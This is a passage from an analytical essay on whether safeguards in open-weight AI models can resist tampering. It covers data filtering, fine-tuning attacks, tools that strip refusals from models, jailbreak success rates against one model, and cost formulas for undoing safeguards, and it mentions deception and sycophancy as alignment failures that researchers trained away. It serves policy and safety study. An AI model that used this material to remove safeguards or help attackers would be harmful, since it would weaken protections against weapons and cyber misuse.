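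Harmful documents also proved hard to tell from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on synthetic documents, and the best was a large general-purpose model following written instructions. When they added this classifier to the filter as a second stage, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous subjects instead of lower. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that the definition of harm is too subtle for written instructions to capture.

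Developers can limit how much filtering the training data weakens a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the documents they removed with others that contained suspicious keywords but passed their classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can be highly effective if the developer has enough computation for pretraining and sets the classifier to flag more text, accepting more false alarms.

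Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer trains the model to store dangerous knowledge in a small part of its weights, then deletes that part. One training run can thus produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish them.

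### Reasoning from general principles

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* disputes the common assumption that dangerous abilities emerge on their own as a model becomes more intelligent. The company argues that in biology, a meaningful share of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents rather than through general reasoning. If so, a developer could withhold those documents from training without affecting ordinary use.

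The company presents this as a hypothesis. It concedes that a capable model might infer what the filter removed, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may not be distinct enough to separate cleanly. It cites evidence from O'Brien and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, but reports no decoupling experiment of its own.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and a smaller version for dangerous abilities by training variants that complied with harmful requests. These variants offered no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open-weight models, which suggests that Inkling's refusals weren't hiding any unusual ability. The company wasn't testing whether dangerous abilities had been separated from general ones, and the result doesn't show that they had, because a model can match its competitors on both.

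The limits of reasoning support the company's hypothesis, because a model can't deduce the result of an experiment if several results are consistent with everything it knows. Even so, a model that reasons better can rule out more possibilities, which leaves fewer experiments to run. Someone without a laboratory might gain little from this, while a well-equipped team could save months.

### The case for separation

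Several experiments suggest that separation gets cleaner as models grow. In the protein models, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more at each larger size, while other performance hardly changed. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medical text, and Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and others that found it in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method also did less damage to biology in their largest model than in their smallest.

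A plausible reason is that a small model has room only for broad patterns, which viral proteins share with other proteins and medical articles share with other articles. A larger model can also store details, which a filter can withhold. More of what a large model gains from its size would then depend on particular documents.

However, the largest of these models has 5 billion parameters, and the experiments compare how much the models absorbed in training. None tested whether a model could reason its way to an answer over many steps. If strong reasoning lets a model rebuild missing knowledge, the effect might appear only in much larger models, and the trend in small ones would not show it.

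The other argument for leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is that it removes the easiest way to misuse one, which is to ask it. Tricking a model into answering achieves little if it lacks the knowledge. The user has to supply documents or retrain the model, and either way needs some idea of what is missing. People who know the least about a subject need the most help, and they are also the least able to find the right papers or judge whether a retrained model's answers are correct. Righetti and colleagues similarly describe filters on biological models as slowing or deterring an adversary without blocking one outright.

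This advantage depends on the user having to search for the missing information. If an agent can search for papers itself, the user doesn't need to know what is missing. Filtering would still protect against unskilled users if models trained on filtered data search badly, but if they search well, much of the benefit would disappear for any subject with a public literature.

### Apple trees and leap years

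A harmless example of factual knowledge is which apple varieties can pollinate each other. Most apple trees need pollen from another variety, but not every other variety works. An ordinary variety carries two versions of a compatibility gene, and pollination fails if both varieties carry the same two. Suppose the gene has 20 versions, which allows 190 possible pairs, and a filter removes every document that gives one particular variety's pair.

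A weak model would have to guess among all 190 pairs. A stronger one might identify the variety's parents from a book on the history of orchards, and the parents' versions from a breeding study that the filter missed. Each parent passes on one version, so if the parents carry four different ones, only four pairs remain. The filter therefore protects less against the more capable model, as the sceptics predict. But no amount of reasoning can determine which of the four is right. That takes a test on the tree or a published table that even a small model could use. Removing the table would barely affect the model's other abilities, since hardly anything else depends on it.

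As an example of skill, suppose a hotel's booking program crashes when a guest tries on 29 February to book the same date next year. A competent programming model would find the fault even if a filter had removed every document that mentions leap-year errors from its training data. It could use general knowledge of the calendar and trace what the program does when it adds one to the year and keeps the day. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of the calendar or its ability to trace a program, which would leave it of little use to programmers. A larger model would be no easier to separate from this skill, and it would find the fault sooner.

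Many security flaws occur because a program mishandles an input its author didn't expect, and the person who repairs such a flaw has to find it in the same way as the person who exploits it. Casper and colleagues still list filtering out hacking ability as an open question. A filter might remove details about particular obscure systems, but it would be much harder to remove the ability to find new flaws in code that the user supplies.

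Biological misuse would probably require both facts and skills. Filtering can withhold experimental findings from a model, but a generally capable model would still be able to plan a project or work out why a step failed. Thinking Machines claims only that a meaningful share of the knowledge is factual, and doesn't estimate how large.

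## Does AI assistance help attackers more than defenders?

Restoring a missing ability to a model takes skills that most people don't have. An attacker has to choose a training method, prepare the data, get the software running on rented hardware, and recognise when the result is good enough. A safeguard that a specialist could remove in a day may therefore stop almost everyone else. But AI agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, are getting better at this kind of work. If an agent can do all of it, an attacker no longer needs those skills, and the only remaining barrier is the cost of the attack.

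The earlier condition for an adequate safeguard, C × p + E > B, combined the costs of expertise and data in E. Splitting them into X for expertise and D for data gives

C × p + X + D > B.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. If a retraining job needed 16 hours of skilled work, using an agent at that rate would cut the cost of expertise, X, from $2,400 to $64. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost only about $50 in computation, so at the human rate, expertise would have been nearly the whole cost apart from data. An agent wouldn't necessarily reduce the cost of data, D. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that good text on a dangerous subject is scarce, data could remain a barrier after expertise has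 stopped being one.

### Ready-made software

Ordinary software already lets people with little expertise undo one kind of safeguard, refusal training. One example is the software that journalists used in the Financial Times test of May 2026. According to The Irish Times, its developer said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release.

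Other counts also show growth in the number of models without safeguards. NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) that Hugging Face, a website where people share open-weight models, listed over 6,000 models with their refusals removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells safety testing and took part in the Financial Times test, told NPR that removing refusals was once a job for a senior employee at a leading AI company and now takes a $400 laptop. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted 75 new models without guardrails on the site in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. It put downloads of all such models at 22 million in 30 days. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 in July and that many remained in November.

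These counts are rough because publishers choose their own labels and the same modified model can appear more than once in different file formats. The number of downloads also isn't the number of people, some of whom are security researchers or police with legitimate reasons. Still, a tenfold rise in about two years is hard to explain unless removing refusals has become much easier or much more popular, and NPR reports that both have happened.

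None of this shows that AI assistance helps attackers. The software follows fixed steps that skilled people worked out once, and it would work just as well without AI agents. People share both the software and the modified models, so for a popular model the average attacker's skill hardly matters as long as someone with the skill is willing to share the result. AI assistance should make the most difference where nobody has shared one, for example with an obscure biological model or a subject that no public copy has restored. That may be why Righetti and colleagues made their prediction about coding agents for biological models in particular.

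The figures also concern refusals, not missing knowledge. With its refusals removed, a filtered model tries to answer but doesn't know how. O'Brien and colleagues needed hours of training on relevant text to restore even part of what their filter had removed. Anyone doing the same would have to gather the text, run the training and check the answers, and ready-made software for removing refusals does none of these.

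### What agents can do unaided

The best recent evidence on the engineering comes from experiments on AI research in general. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and money to rent graphics processors. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

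The agents did all the engineering the research required. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers patched one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

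The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents began with sensible ideas, abandoned them after small, badly designed tests, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the graders knew an AI had written them.

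Most tampering depends more on engineering than on original research. An attacker who wants to undo refusal training or an older unlearning method can copy a published attack, and Kirgis and colleagues report from their other work that AI agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. Original research would matter against a defence that withstood every known attack, but outside testers have beaten most existing defences with fairly ordinary fine-tuning.

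Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide evidence closer to tampering, because their agents fine-tuned open-weight models. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and checked the score. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. The aim was to make models safer, but making them less safe takes much the same engineering. Neither team asked an agent to remove a safeguard, however, so these experiments show that agents have much of the necessary skill, but not how often they would succeed at tampering.

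Some parts of the job also require more than engineering skill. Agents do best when they have a score to improve. Refusals are easy to score because anyone can see whether a model complies. To score restored knowledge, the attacker needs an answer key or enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a wrong answer. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in 2026 that the outputs a model's safeguards allow can help train another model, so finding training text may be a smaller obstacle than it seems.

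The companies that run the best agents can refuse to help attackers. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Such limits might hinder someone inventing a new attack, but a company would find it much harder to block routine fine-tuning, which thousands of its customers do for ordinary reasons. It also couldn't stop an attacker from using an open-weight agent.

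### Automating the defence

Defenders can use the same agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents to work on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves badly, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or giving in to jailbreak prompts. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

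The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

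In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed safety training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the stronger model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This suggests that defenders don't need an agent more capable than the model they want to protect.

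But the study did not test tamper resistance. The closest of the ten failures is jailbreaking, which uses prompts and doesn't change the weights. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, let alone training designed to undo them. Every fix came from fine-tuning a finished model, and safeguards of that kind have been the easiest to remove.

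Agents could in principle search for tamper-resistant training methods in the same way, scoring each method by how well it resists attack, but this would take much more computation. Training 150 candidates for half an hour each takes 75 processor-hours. Attacking each one once, with an attack like the longest in *Deep Ignorance*, which took about 17 hours on two processors, would add 5,100. Data filtering, the most durable known defence, would be the hardest to improve by trial and error. It would take even more computation, because every new filter needs a model trained from scratch. By the formula used earlier, pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 22,800 exaFLOPs, or about $75,000 at $3.30 per exaFLOP, so 150 candidates would cost over $11 million. Defenders could do most of the search on smaller models if the results carried over to larger ones.

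A search also optimises for whatever its score rewards, so if the score covers five attacks, the agents may find a defence that stops those five but fails against a sixth. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimise for a single test, the resulting improvement didn't generalise. Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR without agents, and it also held up much better against their own attacks than against other people's.

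*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if AI agents do safety research, their results could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much of that research involves judgements that are hard to check. A developer might then publish a model's weights with more confidence than the evidence justified. The developer may only discover the mistake after release, whereas an attacker whose agent makes a mistake usually finds out quickly, because the model still refuses or still gets the answers wrong.

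Agents' current weaknesses probably also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can often use a known method, but a defender who wants large gains in tamper resistance needs a new idea, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were worst at pursuing new ideas. This disadvantage may not last, because better research agents might discover a strong defence as easily as a strong attack, and one such defence could protect every later model.

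### One move against many

Even if agents helped both sides equally, timing would favour the attacker. The developer of an open-weight model can't improve the safeguards in copies that people have downloaded, while an attacker can try again whenever better methods or agents appear.

Suppose attack i costs aᵢ and becomes available at time tᵢ. The cost of the cheapest attack available at time t is

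C(t) = the smallest aᵢ among attacks with tᵢ ≤ t.

The list of attacks grows over time, so C(t) can fall even if the price of computation never changes, but it can't rise. If the cheapest attack at release costs $50,000 and somebody publishes one a year later that costs $2,000, the developer can protect its next model against the new attack, but the copies already on people's computers will still be vulnerable. AI assistance makes this worse by speeding up the discovery of new attacks and lowering the cost of carrying out old ones.

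Developers of open-weight models can try to improve their safeguards with each new model. If each is better protected than the last, attackers may have to use older, less capable ones. This helps only if the older models are not capable enough for the attacker's purpose.

### Giving the defender more moves

Developers can reduce the asymmetry by doing more defensive work before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time the company would test and strengthen the safeguards and give access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

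The two-week delay doesn't seem to have been enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed the model's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and outsiders can't tell how much the delay improved the model without a test from before it. A longer delay would help only if the developer had a defence it could strengthen with more time.

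Before release, a developer could also have the best available agents attack the model thousands of times. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so testing with the strongest closed agents might show what attackers with open-weight agents will be able to do several months later. But the model's weights will stay in circulation for years, and the tests wouldn't show much about what attackers will be able to do after those first months.

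Websites can take down modified copies of released models. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others still available in November, including one from the same publisher. The site's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems, and a model that merely never refuses may not violate them. Takedowns make modified models harder to find, which can matter for casual users, but they don't affect copies people already have. The developer of the software in the Financial Times test told NPR he was working to keep the software available if websites remove the models people make with it.

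The asymmetry can be reversed more fully if defenders protect the software a model could attack, rather than the model's weights. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. By its account, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and about five months passed before a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was released. Those vulnerabilities may not all have been fixed, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that restricted release works. Still, software maintainers can keep fixing flaws after a dangerous model is public, and they can use the same model to find them. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into cybersecurity, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

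A head start helps defenders most where repairs are quick. A software company can often send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, although many customers install it late. Vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to put in place, so a five-month head start would help less against biological misuse, and more would depend on how long the safeguard in the model's weights resists tampering.

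## Do falling computing costs limit what any safeguard can achieve?

An attacker who wants a capable model without a safeguard can either undo the safeguard or train a comparable model from scratch. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the cost of training from scratch therefore limits how much protection any safeguard can give. That cost falls every year because chips do more computation per dollar and developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. If it falls far enough, even a perfect safeguard will not deter attackers.

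### The cost of starting from scratch

The essay's example is Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model with 40 billion parameters that cost an estimated $10 million to train. A safeguard on Evo 2 that cost $20 million to undo would be no better than one that cost $10 million, since nobody would pay more to remove the safeguard than to train a new model.

To project how fast the ceiling falls, the essayist takes two rates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Hardware performance per dollar has improved about 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together they reduce the cost by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year. If a training run costs S today and its cost falls by a factor of g a year, it will cost B after

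t = ln(S ÷ B) ÷ ln g years.

If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, a $10 million run will cost less than $100,000 after about 3.2 years and less than $10,000 after about 4.8. The essayist gives about 4 and 6 years, but the essay's assumptions leave defenders less time than that. If only hardware improves, costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the same drops take about 14 and 21 years. The essayist treats 1.4 as the minimum and 4.2 as uncertain, because algorithms tend to improve in jumps.

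The ceiling is already low for small models. Pretraining Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, or $19,000 at $3.30 per exaFLOP. Even a perfect safeguard on that model would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for less than two years if only hardware improved, and for about five months if the cost of training fell by a factor of 4.2 a year. This matters particularly in biology, because specialised biological models are usually smaller than frontier language models and developers typically publish their weights.

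Existing safeguards are far below the ceiling. Pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 1,800 times as much computation as the longest attack on it. The ceiling therefore limits how much future safeguards can improve, but does little to explain why current ones are weak.

### Why the real limit may be lower

The essayist thinks the true maximum could be well below the full cost of training. Pretraining covers mostly material that is irrelevant to any particular misuse, while fine-tuning can concentrate on the relevant part. In the protein data that Maiwald and colleagues used, viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8% of the entries. Training a model on those alone would take roughly a twentieth of the computation for the same number of passes through the data. This model would probably be worse than one trained on all the data, since protein models also learn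 something about viruses from other proteins, but it might be good enough for an attacker.

If another developer publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard, an attacker can also download that model instead of paying to train a replacement. The essayist calls this a single-defector problem. Developers worldwide would have to adopt a good safeguard, voluntarily or because governments required it, and one developer that didn't could make everyone else's safeguards much less useful.

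The ceiling can also make a safeguard's extra strength useless long before the safeguard reaches it. The cost of undoing a safeguard and the cost of training a new model probably fall at different rates, though the essayist applies the same rate to both. Many algorithmic advances are new designs that let future models perform as well with less computation. They don't shrink existing models, so someone who fine-tunes Evo 2 still has to pass every token through 40 billion weights. Better optimisers can help with fine-tuning too, and people may discover cheaper attacks. Without either, the cost of undoing the safeguard would fall only with the price of hardware.

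Suppose the cost of undoing a safeguard falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, the cost of training from scratch falls by a factor of 4.2, and the attacker has $10,000. A safeguard on a $10 million model that costs $50,000 to undo at release would last about 4.8 years, which is also when the attacker could afford to train a replacement. A safeguard that cost $1 million to undo would last nearly 14 years, but the attacker would no longer need to undo it after 4.8. Against this attacker, raising the initial cost of undoing the safeguard above about $50,000 adds no protection. That $50,000 is half a per cent of the training cost, but still far more than it costs to attack any safeguard tested so far.

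### How fast the cost would have to grow with model size

Today's safeguards might become expensive enough to undo if the cost rises with model size. The essayist models this as a power law,

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)^k,

where C₀ is the cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost on a model with N parameters, and k is the scaling exponent.

After T years, the cost has fallen to C ÷ g^T. For it to be at least as large as the attacker's budget B,

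C₀ · (N/N₀)^k ≥ B · g^T.

Dividing by C₀ and taking logarithms gives the smallest exponent that works:

k = ln(B · g^T / C₀) / ln(N/N₀).

The essayist sets B at $10,000 and T at 3 years, and starts from a model with 7 billion parameters. Over three years, costs fall by a factor of about 2.7 at the slower rate and 74 at the faster one, so undoing the safeguard at release must cost about $27,000 or $741,000. The essayist sets C₀ at $200, an estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, and also tries values up to $10,000 to represent better safeguards.

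For a model with 70 billion parameters, N/N₀ is 10. If the starting cost is $200 and only hardware improves, k must be at least ln(137) ÷ ln(10), or about 2.1. The results for the other cases are below.

| Cost to undo at 7 billion parameters | Yearly fall in cost | k needed at 70 billion | k needed at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.4× | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| $200 | 4.2× | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| $10,000 | 1.4× | 0.4 | 0.2 |
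| $10,000 | 4.2× | 1.9 | 0.9 |

If tampering costs $200 to start with, that cost has to grow faster than model size in every case. If it grew in proportion to model size, only models with more than about 960 billion parameters would be protected for three years, and only if algorithms stopped improving. The essayist concludes that for models below a trillion parameters, safeguards probably need either a cost that grows faster than model size (an exponent above 1) or a starting cost ten to a hundred times higher than today's best.

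The essayist also suggests giving low priority to safeguards if the cost of undoing them doesn't grow faster than model size, unless they work in some way other than by raising costs. The formula doesn't really support this, because a high starting cost can make up for a low exponent over a wide range of sizes. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo at 7 billion parameters and has an exponent of 0.9 costs more to undo than one that starts at $200 with an exponent of 1.8, up to about 540 billion parameters. Developers of models below that size would do better with the first safeguard.

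### The measured exponents

The essayist knew of no measured exponents, although Rathi and Radford had published a comparison of model sizes in early 2026. In a footnote, the essayist mentions that a group was studying the question in protein models, presumably Maiwald and colleagues, since the essayist thanks Maiwald as a mentor.

The essayist could have taken an upper limit on k from Rathi and Radford's results. For every safeguard they tested, the attack's share of pretraining computation fell as models grew, so k was below 2. The exponents of 2.1 and 3.6 that a 70-billion-parameter model would need are higher than any of these safeguards achieved.

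The exponents calculated earlier from Glarou and Jaggi's results are about 0.9 for document filtering, 1.2 for token filtering and 1.8 for suppression. For the protein models, the exponent was between 1.2 and 1.5. Suppression seems to reach the 1.8 needed at 700 billion parameters, but that threshold assumes that undoing the safeguard costs $200 at 7 billion. Undoing suppression in a model with 1 billion parameters took about four cents of computation. With an exponent of 1.8, the cost would reach only about $5,000 at 700 billion parameters, less than the $27,000 needed for the safeguard to last three years. If the protein models' trend continued up to 40 billion parameters, the size of Evo 2, undoing the filter would cost between $1,000 and $4,000, which an attacker with $10,000 could afford on the day of release.

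A small error in the exponent makes a large difference when extrapolating to much larger models. For the last step up in the protein models, the exponent ranges from 0.7 to 1.2. Across a hundredfold increase in model size, the cost would rise 25-fold at the low end of that range and 250-fold at the high end. No one knows whether the exponent stays the same, either. Maiwald and colleagues are more hopeful than the essayist on this point and suggest that the rising cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

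The experiments also count a safeguard as circumvented only when the model fully recovers its lost ability, while the essayist counts it as circumvented once the model has enough dangerous ability to meaningfully help an attacker. A very large model may reach that point after recovering only part of what it lost. The exponent that matters to an attacker would then be lower than the measured ones, but experiments on models too weak to reach a dangerous level can't show how much lower.

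### The starting cost

The $200 figure is the essayist's rough estimate. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about $50, and the two figures may differ because they cover different numbers of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which comes to $170 at $5 per processor-hour. Maiwald and colleagues take this to be the time for all four attacks, and estimate that a single attack took about ten processor-hours. Counting operations supports the lower figure, since 12.6 exaFLOPs at $3.30 each comes to about $42.

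With a starting cost of $50, the exponents needed under hardware progress alone rise from 2.1 to 2.7 at 70 billion parameters and from 1.1 to 1.4 at 700 billion.

Both figures are the price of the longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, not the cost of undoing the safeguard, since the filtered models still substantially resisted those attacks. Full recovery might cost more by the same method or less by a better one. The essayist acknowledges that treating $200 as the circumvention cost is a simplification.

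### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is even less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the gain at roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. The table applies these rates to a $10 million training run, assuming in every case that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year.

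| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total yearly fall in cost | Years until below $100,000 | Years until below $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4× | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 2× | 2.8× | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 3× | 4.2× | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6× | 8.4× | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 60× | 84× | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Whether the ceiling rules out three years of protection depends on how fast costs fall within this range. If the total fall is tenfold a year, a $10 million run costs $10,000 after three years. If costs fall any faster, no safeguard on a model like Evo 2 could keep out an attacker with $10,000 for that long. To reach the tenfold rate, better algorithms would have to cut costs about sevenfold a year, which is above the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but well inside the one in *The Closing Window*.

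The estimates differ partly because the gain is hard to measure directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an earlier model's abilities with less training computation. It warns that careless use of this method could turn a fivefold reduction in computation between two models released a month apart into an apparent yearly improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

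The gains also appear to be smaller for people with small budgets. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

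Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that save more computation as training runs get larger. The biggest was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that it needed about 77 times as much at the scale of training runs in 2017.

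The ceiling argument depends on the cost of a training run eventually falling from $10 million today to $10,000. If algorithmic gains are smaller for smaller training runs, the cost will fall more slowly than the essayist expects. With algorithmic gains of 1.5-fold a year, plus better hardware, the fall would take about nine years instead of five. Gains are probably faster than that for a model like Evo 2, because it has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest models in these experiments, which had 29 million.

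Gundlach and colleagues also find that the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Much of the historical gain came from abandoning the LSTM, a step that can't be repeated. To make a current model cheaper to reproduce, researchers would have to improve on the methods its developer used. Past rates are therefore weak evidence about how fast the ceiling will fall.

### What a delay is worth

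The essayist sees safeguards as a way to delay attackers and uses three years as a target, without arguing that three years would be enough. How much delay a stronger safeguard adds depends heavily on how fast the cost of undoing it falls. Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to undo adds 1.6 years if the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, but 6.8 years if it falls only as hardware improves. If fine-tuning an existing model gets cheaper mainly through better hardware, improving safeguards adds considerably more time than the essayist's faster rate implies, at least until the attacker can afford to train a replacement.

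Any such delay also starts late. The essayist warns that a safeguard that takes two years to develop might be irrelevant by the time it is ready. If costs fell 4.2-fold a year, the cost of reproducing Evo 2 would drop from $10 million to about $570,000 in that time. But a developer would put the new safeguard on a new model, which may cost much more to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Even if hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, spending on those runs would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The ceiling is therefore rising with each new frontier model, although it begins to fall for each model once it has been trained.

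A higher training cost adds relatively little to the time before an attacker can afford to train an equivalent model, because that time grows only with the logarithm of the cost. A model that cost $1 billion to train would be a hundred times as expensive as Evo 2. But if training costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, an attacker with $10,000 could train its equivalent after about 8 years, compared with 4.8 years for Evo 2.

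The same limit applies to other ways of restricting access to a dangerous model. Keeping a model's weights private protects against an attacker only until the attacker can train something similar. *The Closing Window* makes a related argument about government monitoring of large computing clusters. As training gets cheaper, people could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, and if a single consumer graphics processor were enough, controlling computation would probably become infeasible. Falling costs are therefore a reason to prepare for dangerous models becoming widely available, but they don't show that tamper resistance is a worse way to gain time than keeping the weights private.

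Computation is also only part of an attacker's costs. Training a model from scratch takes more data and skill than fine-tuning one, so the ceiling on total cost is higher than the ceiling on computing cost alone, although AI agents may make that skill less valuable. Where the right text is scarce, data could be the larger obstacle, and cheaper chips would not reduce it. The documents and test questions for *Deep Ignorance* cost more than twenty times the budget of the essayist's attacker.

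An attacker who has a working model still faces other costs. The essayist points out that the expense of making a biological weapon may stop people with little money more effectively than the price of computation does. Anyone who can pay for the laboratory work and turning the result into a weapon may not be put off by another $10,000.

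## Does more capability demand stronger protection?

The longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $50 each. Attacks this cheap do little harm while the models are too weak to help anyone make a weapon, but they would be alarming if they worked on a model that could. A safeguard that stays equally hard to remove can still become inadequate as models improve, because removing it gives attackers more dangerous capabilities and attracts people with more money.

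### Keeping expected harm constant

The expected harm from tampering is the chance that someone malicious removes the safeguard, P, multiplied by the harm that removal enables, H. If P is 10% and H is $1 billion, the expected harm is $100 million. If H could reach $10 billion for the next model, its developer has to reduce P to 1% to keep the expected harm the same.

How much more expensive removal has to become depends on how many attackers a higher price deters. As an illustration, suppose that

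P = (b/C)^a,

where C is the cost of removing the safeguard, b rises and falls with attackers' budgets, and a measures how quickly attackers drop out as the cost rises above b. Then P × H stays constant if C grows in proportion to

b × H^(1/a).

When the possible harm grows tenfold, the cost of tampering has to grow tenfold if a is 1, about threefold if a is 2, and a hundredfold if a is 0.5. If attackers' budgets also triple, the cost has to triple on top of that increase. The true value of a is unknown.

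Protection may still keep up. If a model ten times as large could do twice as much harm, and budgets stayed the same, then with a equal to 1 the cost of removal would only have to double. Even document filtering would exceed that, because with an exponent of about 0.9 its removal cost would grow roughly eightfold. But doubling the cost only keeps the risk at its starting level, and harm probably doesn't grow so smoothly. A model may be nearly useless for making a weapon until it can help with the hardest step, and then become so useful that a gradual rise in cost would not offset the added harm.

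Developers can also make models more capable without making them much more expensive to retrain. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that uses only 41 billion of them for each token. The computation needed for an attack depends mainly on the smaller number. An attack as long as the longest in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 75 exaFLOPs, or $250 at $3.30 per exaFLOP. If the model used all 975 billion parameters for each token, the same attack would cost nearly $5,900. The attacker would still need enough memory to hold the whole model, so the real saving is smaller.

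### What removing refusals releases

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models as their developers released them with the same models after safeguard removal. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each version of a model they calculated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

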